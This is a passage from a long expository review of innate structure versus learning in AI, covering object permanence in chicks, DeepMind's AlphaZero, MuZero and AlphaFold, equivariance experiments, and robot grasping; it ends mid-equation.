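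The masks also solved much of the problem in advance. Outside a simulation, no one supplies a perfect outline of every plum in a crate, with a guarantee that plum 7 in one frame is plum 7 in the next. PLATO shows that learning physics is easy for a system that starts with objects already separated and tracked, which is roughly what Spelke thinks infants have. Other systems have even more built in, such as ADEPT, which combines rough object shapes with a ready-made physics simulator.

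### One built-in cue for finding hands

A designer can also build in a cue that leads a system to a concept. Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman (2012) did this for hands in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*. Infants learn to recognise hands early. But hands constantly change shape and cover little of what a baby sees, so a system that looks for the most common patterns in video is unlikely to pick them out. The researchers built in a detector for "mover" events, in which a moving patch of the image reaches a still patch, which then moves or changes. For example, when a hand picks up a cup, the region of the cup changes after the hand arrives. The detector ignores a curtain blowing across an empty wall because the wall looks the same afterwards.

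The detector has no information about fingers or skin. It collects image patches that moved something, most of which show hands, and the system learns from them what hands look like. It also learns where hands usually are in relation to faces and bodies, which helps it recognise hands that are still or have an unusual shape. The system also learns from these events to judge where people are looking, because people usually look at a thing as they take hold of it. Mover events were a better training signal than the other cues the researchers tried.

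Like Byrnes's circuit for slithering movement, this form of nativism needs very little innate content. An evolved mover detector could be much simpler than an evolved picture of a hand, and the learned concept would still be specific to hands. Finding that very young infants recognise hands would not show whether they were born with the concept or only with the cue.

### Learning from a child's head camera

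In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, without labels or any built-in idea of objects. On average, the best networks did about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet. They could locate objects in pictures, although their internal representations depended less on the main object than the ImageNet network's did. Other networks, trained on the same video to fill in hidden parts of an image, got the rough outline and colour of an object right but not its details.

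Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) added speech in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a network to match each moment in 61 hours of one child's video to what people said at the time. Given the name of a thing, such as a ball, the network picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

More recordings have since become available. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes the BabyView collection, with more than 800 hours of video from 31 children. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports that a model trained only on 868 hours of such video, about three months of waking life, could compete with leading supervised models on a range of visual tasks without any training on those tasks. Researchers get answers from the model by changing its input and comparing its predictions.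 For example, if they shift one patch of a plum in a picture, the parts that the model predicts will move with it show the plum's extent.

These models make it hard to argue that a child's visual experience is too poor to learn about objects from. But the children chose where to look. A toddler who turns a cup over and holds it up to her face creates useful training data, and whatever made her do so may be innate.

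### Objects that reappear in the wrong place

A machine that learns about objects shows only that such knowledge can be learned. To find out whether an animal does learn it, experimenters can change the evidence the animal gets from experience. Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) did this with chicks in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*.

In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with one moving object and nothing that could hide it. Then two screens appeared, and the object went behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the first minute. In a harder version, one screen moved to the middle, covered the object and moved back with the object hidden behind it. Seven of the eight chicks went to the correct screen.

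The second experiment used two virtual worlds, with four chicks in each. In the natural world, an object that went behind a screen always reappeared from behind the same screen, while in the unnatural world it always reappeared from behind the opposite one. Both rules were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of examples of one and none of the other. When the researchers then left the screens up, all eight chicks went to the screen the object had gone behind, including the four from the unnatural world, which had never seen it come back from there.

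Eight chicks is a small sample, but they completed more than a thousand trials each on average, and their choices were consistent. Instead of believing in hidden objects, a chick might be following a simpler rule, such as going to the screen that last covered the thing it wants. But the chicks from the unnatural world could not have learned that rule from the events they saw, because those events contradicted it. A network that simply fitted its predictions to that world would expect the object behind the opposite screen. So V-JEPA's success does not show that chicks learn object permanence by watching things disappear and return.

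It would also be wrong to infer from the chicks that a machine needs object permanence built in. A chick has to follow its mother within days of hatching, whereas an engineer can train a robot's network on years of video before switching the robot on. The chicks' expectation is also rigid. If a covered conveyor in the fruit robot's warehouse carried plums from left to right, a robot with the chicks' expectation would keep waiting for them on the left. A designer might prefer an assumption that evidence can overturn, like Wilson's soft biases.

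Some empiricists, from Locke to the philosopher Jesse Prinz, have argued that a theory in which all knowledge is learned is simpler than one that also includes innate ideas. Cain answers that spiders do not learn to spin webs, so a mind without specialised innate parts would be an exception among animals, and it is unclear which theory is simpler. The chick experiment does not settle the general question, but empiricists would have to explain why its thousands of lessons had no effect.

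Chicks may learn before hatching that objects persist. Long before an animal can see, waves of activity sweep across its retina. Each wave holds together and moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Wood and colleagues suggest that these waves may prepare the brain to expect objects to persist, and that a critical period then fixes the expectation. They think AI systems might also benefit from a "prenatal" phase of training. Seeing objects move jerkily in plain view does damage chicks' object permanence, so experience can still alter the expectation.

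Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested part of this idea by training transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of retinal waves, with settings taken from chicks. As in the visual systems of newborn animals, early layers became sensitive to edges, while later layers became sensitive to shapes and responded to larger areas of the image. A chick whose visual system developed this way would hatch with structure learned from signals its own retina produced. That structure would count as innate by the usual test, presence at birth, but not if innate means unlearned. The experiment did not test whether these networks predict that a hidden object will stay where it went.

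## AlphaZero and AlphaFold: structure built in and later removed

One way to find out what a built-in component contributes is to remove it and train the system again. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has done this with two of its best-known programs. In successors to AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, it removed the built-in knowledge of the board's symmetries and then the rules of the game. It later removed a built-in treatment of rotation from the protein-folding program AlphaFold. Each successor performed at least as well overall, and each kept a good deal of other built-in structure.

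### What AlphaGo Zero started with

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after learning partly from games played by human experts. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It used no human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. They described it as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate.

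The program learns by playing against itself:

1. A neural network examines a position. It gives each possible move a probability, p, and estimates the result with a number v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).
2. A tree search looks ahead from the position. It follows 1,600 lines of imagined play, using the rules to work out each new position and the network to judge it. Moves that turn out well get more visits. The share of visits that each move gets, π, is usually a better guide than p.
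3. The program picks a move according to π and continues until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where the sum covers all the moves. A small extra term penalises strong connections.

Suppose the network gives two moves 50% each and estimates v at 0.2, but the search gives the first move 75% of the visits and the player goes on to win. The first part of the formula is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is 0.69, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search by giving the moves 75% and 25%. Training therefore moves the network's probabilities toward those of its own search, and a better network makes the next search better. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

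Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go that they had supplied:

- the rules, which the search uses to find legal moves, work out positions and score finished games;
- a scoring method that gives a definite result even if the players stop before settling their borders;
- the shape of the board, since the network receives each position as an image of 19 by 19 points;
- the board's symmetries, since rotating or reflecting a position gives eight equivalent versions, and swapping the colours changes almost nothing.

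Marcus disputed the blank-slate description in his 2018 paper. He said the built-in structure also included the tree search and the convolutional layers, whose settings suited Go. He pointed to the designers' expertise as well. Ten of them had worked on AlphaGo, and another was the European champion Fan Hui. He thought the program was narrower in some ways than a person, who can play on a board of another size, or try to lose, without relearning the game.

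DeepMind and Marcus agree on nearly all the facts. DeepMind's list covers what an engineer would have to replace before the program could learn a different game, so it leaves out general tools such as search and convolution. Its researchers used "tabula rasa" to mean that the program had no human games or strategy to learn from. Marcus used it to mean a learner with almost no structure, and his objection is correct in that sense.

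Search contributed a great deal to AlphaGo Zero's strength. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which did search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. The network had also learned from search during training, so even the lower rating overstates how well it would have played had search not been used in training either.

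Marcus thinks this supports nativists such as Noam Chomsky, who hold that learning a language requires innate machinery for representing trees. The argument is weak, because a tree of possible moves differs from the structure of a sentence. Marcus himself suspects that people learn to look ahead in games rather than inherit a procedure for it.

### Removing the symmetries

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Rotating a chess position changes its meaning, because pawns move only forward. The designers therefore stopped using rotations and reflections, even for Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero still won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, which had used the symmetries to produce eight times as much training data.

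The comparison does not isolate the effect of the symmetries, because AlphaZero also updated its network differently. The result is also limited because a program that plays against itself can produce as many games as its computing budget allows, so extra copies of each position matter less than they would for a learner with a fixed set of examples.

Convolution was a less natural choice for chess than for Go. In Go, the same rules hold almost everywhere on the board, and capturing stones depends on neighbouring points. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, point out that neither is true of chess. A pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. A filter three squares wide passes information one square further per layer, so a network needs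 seven layers to connect opposite edges of a chessboard, and AlphaZero had enough. In a match of 1,000 games against the leading chess program Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Built-in structure that fits the problem only roughly can evidently still help, or at least do little harm.

AlphaZero still had the rules of each game built into its search and into its network's input and output. For chess, the input recorded whether each side could castle and how often a position had occurred, and the output had a separate place for each kind of move a piece can make. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero's method as a general way of learning, though one tested on only three games, and adds that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

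### MuZero learns its own version of the rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took the rules out of the search. Their program, MuZero, has three learned functions in place of AlphaZero's one:

- h turns the positions seen so far into an internal state s, which is an array of numbers;
- g takes a state and a possible move, and returns the next state and any immediate reward;
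- f takes a state and returns the move probabilities p and the estimated result v.

When AlphaZero considers a queen move, its search calculates the resulting board. MuZero's search instead passes the current state and the move to g, which returns another array of numbers. Training follows the real game for five moves at a time and adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards, results and move probabilities are right. The internal state doesn't have to look like a board, or even contain enough information to reconstruct one.

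| Use of the rules in AlphaZero's search | What MuZero does |
|---|---|
| Work out the position after each imagined move | Predicts the next internal state with g |
| Exclude illegal moves everywhere in the search | Excludes them only for the move it is about to play; learns to ignore the rest because they never occur in its games |
| Stop when the game is over and use the real result | Searches on past the end, and learns to keep predicting the same result |

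MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go, although its network was smaller. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it at Go with searches of up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Small errors in its learned rules could have accumulated over such long searches, but it played as well as a program with the exact rules.

It also played 57 Atari video games, with only the screen images and its own past actions as input. It scored higher than the best earlier program on 42 of them. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, its median score was 2,041%. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester got 4,753 points.

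The table below shows which parts DeepMind removed and when.

| Built-in element | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections of the Go board | Yes | No | No |
| Rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal moves in the current position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grid-shaped input and convolution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MuZero also used a hand-designed representation of moves. For chess, one grid marked the square a piece leaves and another marked where it lands. The network received the last 100 chess positions because it could not predict some draws without them. MuZero played its training games in an environment that enforced the rules, so it saw only legal play. MuZero shows that a program can learn to plan without being told how a game works, but it does not show that a program can learn without search or a grid.

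Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much the search mattered in the Atari game Ms. Pacman by replacing MuZero's training method with one that uses no search, while keeping the network the same size. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But once trained, the ordinary MuZero played Atari games well even when it skipped the search and made the move its network ranked highest. In Atari, the search mattered most during learning, like the positional codes that Gelberg and colleagues removed from trained language models. In Go it also remained important after training, and longer searches made MuZero much stronger.

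### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts where its atoms end up. Rotating the whole protein changes its atoms' coordinates but not its shape. AlphaFold 2 had this fact built into its structure module, which produces the coordinates. The module gave each amino acid its own origin and axes, called a frame, and described the positions of other parts of the protein relative to that frame.

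A flat example shows why this works. Amino acid A is at (0, 0) and faces up the page, and B is at (0, 1), so B is one unit straight ahead of A. After a quarter turn clockwise, A faces right and B is at (1, 0), which is still one unit straight ahead. In general, if R is the rotation that gives A's orientation, B's position relative to A is R⁻¹(x_B − x_A). A rotation Q of the whole protein turns this into

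(QR)⁻¹(Qx_B − Qx_A) = R⁻¹Q⁻¹Q(x_B − x_A) = R⁻¹(x_B − x_A),

so the network's calculation is the same as before.

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, removed the frames. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, a method also used in image generators. In training, the designers add random noise to the true coordinates of the atoms, and the network learns to recover the originals. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. The designers also rotate and shift the training examples at random. The same atom may be at (0, 1) in one example and (1, 0) in another, and the network has to learn that the shape is the same.

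The designers had several reasons for the change. In experiments with AlphaFold 2, removing most of the structure module's complexity had reduced accuracy only modestly. The frames suited amino acids, but the new version also had to handle DNA, RNA, drug molecules and ions, for which such frames are awkward. AlphaFold 2 had also needed carefully tuned penalties to stop it from producing chemically implausible shapes. With diffusion, the network learns fine chemical detail by removing small amounts of noise, so the designers could drop most of these penalties.

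AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessor on single proteins and on proteins bound to each other. On 428 examples of a protein with a small molecule attached, it did far better than standard docking programs, even though those programs use the protein's solved structure. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, a review of AI in structural biology, describes AlphaFold 3's structure module as lacking almost everything people had credited for AlphaFold 2's success.

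AlphaFold 3 is good evidence that built-in rotational equivariance is unnecessary, but it does not show that equivariance is useless. Its designers changed many things at once and did not compare the final system with an otherwise identical one that had the symmetry built in. They also kept other structure. AlphaFold 3 still represents the protein as a table of relations between pairs of its parts and still uses sequences of related proteins from other species, though less than before. Its predictions are less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

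One drawback of the change was that a diffusion model tends to invent a plausible shape for stretches of a protein that have no fixed one. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data, because that model usually drew such stretches as long, loose loops. AlphaFold 3 therefore learned partly from the predictions of a system with the frames built in.

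The other drawback was mirror-image errors. Many molecules have two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and living things usually use only one of them. AlphaFold 2 built each amino acid from a template with the correct handedness. AlphaFold 3 places each atom separately and sometimes produces the wrong form, even though its input specifies the right one. To reduce these errors, the designers generate several predictions from different random starting points and penalise those with the wrong handedness when ranking them, but 4.4% of the predictions for proteins with small molecules still contained such an error.

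The mirror-image errors came from dropping the templates, not from dropping equivariance. No rotation turns a left hand into a right one, so a network could handle every rotation correctly and still build the mirror image.

### Equivariance as data and computing power grow

AlphaFold 3 belongs to a wider argument about whether large networks still benefit from built-in symmetry. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this under controlled conditions. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. A network receives the objects' positions at two moments and predicts them at a third. One transformer had rotations, reflections and shifts built in, and the other had to learn them. Brehmer and colleagues trained both on budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and fitted a curve to each one's lowest achievable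 error, where C is the number of operations:

ordinary transformer: error = 1.03 / C^0.268
equivariant transformer: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's error was about half the other network's at every budget. The formulas give a ratio between the two errors of 2.3 at the smallest budget and 1.8 at the largest. If the formulas held at larger budgets, the curves would meet at about 10²⁷ operations, around a hundred times the budget of the largest language models of 2024. But the exponents are too uncertain to show whether the gap is closing, and Brehmer and colleagues make no claims beyond the range they tested.

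They also varied the amount of data while keeping the computation fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. With fewer examples, the equivariant network's lead over the ordinary one was much larger. Augmentation removed this lead when the networks trained on the same examples thousands of times, because the ordinary network then received each scene in many orientations. When the networks trained on each example only once, augmentation had no effect and the equivariant network stayed ahead.

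The equivariant network's advantage is smaller in practice than these figures suggest, because they measure operations rather than training time. Two networks that perform the same number of operations could differ up to tenfold in training time, partly because existing software ran the equivariant one less efficiently. If that whole difference counted against the equivariant network, an ordinary transformer could perform ten times as many operations in the same time. According to the first formula, an ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error, so ten times as much would reduce its error by a factor of 1.85, nearly enough to catch up.

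Both networks also had other structure built in. Brehmer and colleagues made each one move every object as a rigid whole, which improved predictions substantially, and neither depended on the order in which it received the objects' surfaces. The experiment therefore compares two networks that differ by one symmetry, on a single physics problem. Results on other problems, such as the small molecules in the 2025 comparison, are mixed.

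Large networks learn symmetries that nobody built in. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured the equivariance of 410 image classifiers, meaning how closely they followed shifts and other changes to their input. Larger networks, more data and better training methods all improved equivariance more than an architectural fix designed for the purpose. But the networks were less equivariant on new images than on their training images, and least on images of unfamiliar kinds. Built-in equivariance does not weaken like this, which matters most for a machine working in surroundings its designers did not anticipate.

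### Sutton and Brooks

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out the general case against built-in knowledge in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helped at first, but then progress slowed, and search and learning, two general methods that could use more computing power, overtook those systems. He advised researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, agents or symmetries and to build in only methods that can discover such things.

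The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people designed convolution to deal with shifts, and that they also design the architecture of each new network. He thought a fair comparison should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity, training data and electricity. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper as fast as it had.

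As Sutton's argument would predict, DeepMind removed the symmetries and then the rules, while AlphaZero and MuZero kept search and learning, the two methods he recommends. The results of Brehmer and colleagues are harder to reconcile with his view, because a built-in symmetry kept its advantage while computation grew a thousandfold. His view also fits AlphaFold only partly. More computing power does not produce more experimentally solved protein structures, and the designers of AlphaFold 3 had to fill a gap in the data with predictions from an older model. Sutton also accepts convolution and some kinds of invariance as part of modern methods, without explaining why these do not count as human knowledge.

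Brooks's argument fits AlphaFold 3 well, because replacing the frames took many new design decisions. It fits MuZero less well, because one design handled three board games and 57 video games with modest changes, which kept the human effort per game small.

Sutton does not regard every large system as a success for his argument. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use enormous computing power but also take in a great deal of human knowledge through text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. On this view, AlphaGo Zero is a better example than a language model because it learned without human games.

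### Marcus and LeCun

In October 2017, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate between Marcus and LeCun called *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* Marcus proposed ten things that might have to be innate in an AI system:

- representations of objects;
- structured representations, like those of algebra;
- operations on variables;
- the difference between a type of thing and its individual instances;
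- sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals;
- what an object can be used for;
- closeness in space and time;
- causality;
- the principle that a thing stays the same when it moves;
- weighing costs against benefits.

When asked about the list, LeCun said that none of the ten items needed to be innate. Marcus later regretted leaving time off the list. He also noted that LeCun's early work on convolution assumed that a network generalises better when it has more built-in knowledge of its task.

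MuZero's results count against Marcus's argument that DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more of AlphaZero's human knowledge. He had also argued that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game. Less than two years later, MuZero learned to play without access to the rules during its search and lost no strength. It also had no built-in representation of objects, although Atari games are full of them. But two parts of the program resemble items on Marcus's list. Convolution builds in the principle about movement, and the search compares the expected results of different moves.

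Marcus (2022), in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, denies that nativists are against learning. He argues that every learner needs at least one learning mechanism that it did not learn. He also suspects that people have many such mechanisms, some general and some specialised, like the one that makes an animal avoid a flavour after an illness. The argument for one innate mechanism is sound, but Sutton and LeCun could accept it without changing their views on any item on the list of ten.

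In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun gives a more detailed position than he did in the debate. He has long hoped that a system trained to predict video will learn that the world is three-dimensional and contains objects that move independently, but he admits that this has proved much harder than learning from text. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that no intelligence can be fully general, and describes human intelligence as specialised for survival. In his view, an intelligent machine needs to learn an abstract representation of the world, predict the effects of its actions in that representation, and search for actions that achieve a goal. MuZero's three functions and its search are a working example of this design for games, but not for the physical world.

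LeCun would therefore build in how a machine learns and plans, and let it learn about space and objects. V-JEPA's success with hidden objects supports him, although its scores fell almost to chance on harder videos. He also says pure language models cannot plan and enlarging current systems will not be enough. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with these claims, unless its long reasoning counts as search. LeCun accepts that some language models search in a primitive way, by producing many candidate answers and choosing the best.

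He describes eight-month-olds who repeatedly throw toys from a highchair as testing whether everything falls. If young animals learn this way, by correcting wrong predictions, it is also hard to explain why Wood and colleagues' chicks kept their expectation about hidden objects despite thousands of contrary events.

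## Robots: coordinates, cameras and the robot's own body

AlphaZero could make up for missing structure by playing more games against itself. This is harder for a robot arm, because each grasp takes several seconds and a bad one can break something. Engineers therefore give most arms a lot of information before they move. Laflaquière and Hemion (2016) point out in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience* that robots usually rely on models supplied by a designer, even to perceive objects.

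### One grasp, step by step

Suppose the fruit robot's shoulder and elbow turn in a horizontal plane, a vertical slide raises and lowers its hand, and its wrist turns the hand. The upper arm is 40 centimetres long and the forearm 30. The software measures every position in centimetres forward of the robot's base, to its left, and above the table. A camera above the table points straight down, and the top of its image is towards the robot's forward direction. Picking up a plum takes five steps.

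| Step | Calculation | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Find the plum in the image | Pixel 440 across and 180 down, 100 cm from the camera | A trained detector and a depth sensor |
| Locate it relative to the camera | (440 − 320)/600 × 100 = 20 cm to the right; (240 − 180)/600 × 100 = 10 cm towards the top | The lens's focal length (600 pixels) and the image centre (320, 240), from the camera's maker |
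| Locate it relative to the base | The camera is 30 forward, 50 left and 105 up, so the plum's top is 40 forward, 30 left and 5 up | Calibration, in which an engineer photographs a printed marker at a known place |
| Choose where the hand goes | Fingertips 3 cm below the plum's top, so 2 up; wrist 15 cm above them, so 17 up | The hand's own coordinate frame, from its technical drawing |
| Find the joint positions | Shoulder 0°, elbow 90° to the left, wrist back 90° so that the hand faces forward, slide at 17 cm | The lengths of the two arm segments |

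The last step has a second solution, with the shoulder at about 74° and the elbow bent the other way. The robot picks between the two using a rule set by its designer. Sensors in the joints then show when the arm has reached the chosen angles.

This holds only while the hardware stays the same. If somebody pushes the camera 5 centimetres to one side, the hand closes 5 centimetres from the plum. If the camera tilts by 2 degrees, the error at one metre is about 3.5 centimetres. The arm rarely causes such errors, because manufacturers build it from stiff, precisely machined parts. A soft rubber hand, however, has no fixed segments to measure, and even a rigid arm may have to work with a camera that nobody has calibrated.

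### The body: learning what each motor moves

In *Controlling Diverse Robots by Inferring Jacobian Fields with Deep Networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in June 2025) replaced the designer's model of the robot's body with one that a network learns from video. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* describes one of the robots, a soft hand with no internal sensors, curling its fingers around a small object in view of a single camera.

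A Jacobian is a table of how far something moves when each motor moves a little. For the fruit robot's arm in the position above, the table looks like this:

| Point on the arm | Shoulder turns 1° to the left | Elbow turns 1° to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow | 0.70 cm left | No movement |
| Hand | 0.52 cm back and 0.70 cm left | 0.52 cm back |

To move the hand 0.70 centimetres straight to the left, the robot can turn its shoulder 1° to the left and its elbow 1° to the right, because the two backward and forward movements cancel. An engineer gets these numbers from the lengths of the arm segments. A neural Jacobian field gets them from a picture. Given an image I and any point x in space, the network returns a Jacobian J for that point, so that

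δx = J(x, I) δu,

where δu is a small change in the motor commands and δx is the resulting movement of the point. Li and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Choose a safe range for each motor by hand, and place 12 calibrated cameras, which also measure depth, around the robot.
2. Send a random command, wait until the robot stops moving, and take a picture with every camera. Change the command at random and take the pictures again. This goes on for two or three hours.
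3. Use existing software to measure how far each pixel's content moved between the two sets of pictures.
4. Give the network one camera's picture. It estimates the robot's shape and colour, and the Jacobian at each point.
5. From these, calculate what a second camera should have seen and how the pixels there should have moved. Adjust the network to reduce the errors.

After training, the robot needs only one ordinary camera. An operator specifies how some points on the robot should move, for example by recording a video of it doing the task under remote control. Then, about 12 times a second, the software searches for the command that would produce that movement, carries it out and takes a new camera image.

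Li and colleagues tested this on four very different machines.

| Robot | Cost | Error in estimated depth | Error in predicted movement | Error after reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro, a rigid hand with 16 joints | Over $15,000 | 5.0 mm | 1.3 pixels | 2.6° per joint; 3.7 mm at the fingertips |
| Soft platform that bends like a wrist | $1,200 | 1.1 mm | 3.6 pixels | 7.3 mm in a test with added weights |
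| Poppy, a 3D-printed toy arm | $270 | 1.2 mm | 6.8 pixels | Under 6 mm |
| Soft hand driven by air pressure | $300 | 6.5 mm | 1.2 pixels | 5.0 millibars of air pressure |

The pixel errors are for images of 640 by 480 pixels. The last column mixes different measures, so it can't be used to rank the robots. Poppy's movements were the hardest to predict because its cheap motors have a lot of play, yet it could draw the letters "MIT" in the air, a movement absent from its training. The 350 grams of weights on the soft platform made it lean over, and the network hadn't been trained on it in this state. The platform still reached its goals, partly because the robot checks its position on camera after every small movement and can correct a wrong prediction.

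The network also learned, without labels, which motor moves which part, so designers need not supply a model of the body. For soft robots, the learned model replaces what Li and colleagues describe as a month of expert work. It is less useful for rigid robots. Li and colleagues measured its errors on the Allegro hand against the hand's joint sensors and the manufacturer's model of its geometry, which were precise enough to serve as the standard. Anyone who already has such a model gains little from a learned one that is off by 2.6° per joint.

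The simulated rat had to discover from scrambled signals that it lived in three dimensions, whereas this network's designers gave it the cameras' positions, the geometry that relates a point in space to a pixel, and a coordinate system for the points. The network had to learn only the robot's body. Laflaquière and Hemion's naive agent cannot be a complete blank slate, so they give it two drives, to act at random and to predict what follows. The network's training resembles these drives. The method fails when a picture doesn't determine how the body will respond. For example, a camera watching a walking robot may not show whether a foot is touching the ground, and the same motor command has different effects depending on whether it is.

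### The camera: where is the picture taken from?

Many recent robots skip the explicit calculations of the five-step grasp. In imitation learning, people operate the robot by remote control, and a network called a policy learns to turn camera images into the movements they made. The policy doesn't need to be given the camera's position, because with a fixed camera a plum at a given pixel always requires the same movement. If the camera moves, the plum appears at another pixel and the robot reaches for the wrong place.

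Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, compared policies that had to infer the camera's position with policies that received it as an input, encoded pixel by pixel. Each pixel receives light along a straight line, which can be represented by six numbers. Three give its direction d, and the other three give m = p × d, where p is any point on the line and × is the vector product. In the fruit robot's camera, the central pixel's line points straight down, so d = (0, 0, −1). With the camera at (30, 50, 105), m is (−50, 30, 0). If the camera slides 5 centimetres forward, m becomes (−50, 35, 0). If it only moves up, m stays the same because the central pixel's line has not changed.

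The study tested three kinds of policy on six simulated tasks, such as lifting a block, putting a can in its place and rolling a ball. The camera could be anywhere within a half-circle around the scene, and the test positions differed from those in training. Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, are standard imitation learners. The third, SmolVLA, is a small vision-language-action model built on a network trained on images and text, and it had already been trained on data from other robots.

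| Task | ACT, without → with camera position | Diffusion Policy | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 33.6% → 60.6% | 29.1% → 51.1% | 19.6% → 54.4% |
| Pick and place can | 26.7% → 30.9% | 23.1% → 39.3% | 56.0% → 70.0% |
| Assemble square | 10.8% → 18.7% | 2.0% → 2.4% | 22.0% → 26.4% |
| Push | 29.9% → 37.5% | 20.0% → 30.3% | 39.0% → 43.8% |
| Lift upright | 22.9% → 34.6% | 9.5% → 20.7% | 23.6% → 33.4% |
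| Roll ball | 28.7% → 29.7% | 19.9% → 23.7% | 27.6% → 30.4% |

The policy given the camera's position did better in all 18 comparisons, though some gains are tiny and even the better policies fail often. The ACT and Diffusion Policy figures each come from 1,500 attempts. SmolVLA's smaller gains are less certain because its figures each come from 500 attempts with a single trained model.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how policies perform without the camera's position. In one version of each task, the robot always stood at the same place on the table and the table at the same place on the floor. In the other, both places varied between attempts. ACT without the camera's position did worse on all six tasks in the second version, as one would expect if it had been using the table and floor to judge where the camera was. Providing the camera's position helped in both versions, but it helped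 most in the second, where the background was unreliable. The evidence for this shortcut is indirect, since nobody examined the network's internal activity, but any other explanation would have to account for why the background matters so much.

Collecting more views partly makes up for the missing information. On one task, a policy without the camera's position needed demonstrations from several times as many cameras to match one that had it, and a small gap remained with still more cameras. The researchers saw no benefit when they gave the network the camera's position as one block of numbers instead of a line of sight for each pixel. Only the per-pixel format connected the position to what each pixel showed.

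They repeated the comparison with a real arm, three movable cameras and 200 demonstrations for each of three tasks, hiding the background behind green cloth. ACT and Diffusion Policy both improved on every task. Because each setting had only 21 attempts, the results are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. A policy of this kind also needs a good estimate of the camera's position, which is hard to get when surfaces lack texture or the scene changes quickly.

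Other researchers try to make the camera's position irrelevant. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) describes two common ways to do this. One is to show the policy more viewpoints, real or synthetic, and the other is to train the part that processes images to describe a scene the same way from any angle. The paper argues that the second approach can mix what matters for the task with the background, because it describes the whole image. It proposes VILA, which requires only a compact code for the movement to stay the same from different views.

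### Rotation: learning to grasp in 600 attempts

If a plum lies beside a cup and someone turns the whole table by a quarter turn, the best grasp turns with it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Robot Grasp Learning Using Equivariant Models*, built this into a network that looks at a tray from above. They assumed that the chance r of a successful grasp depends only on how the hand lies relative to the scene:

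r(s, a) = r(gs, ga),

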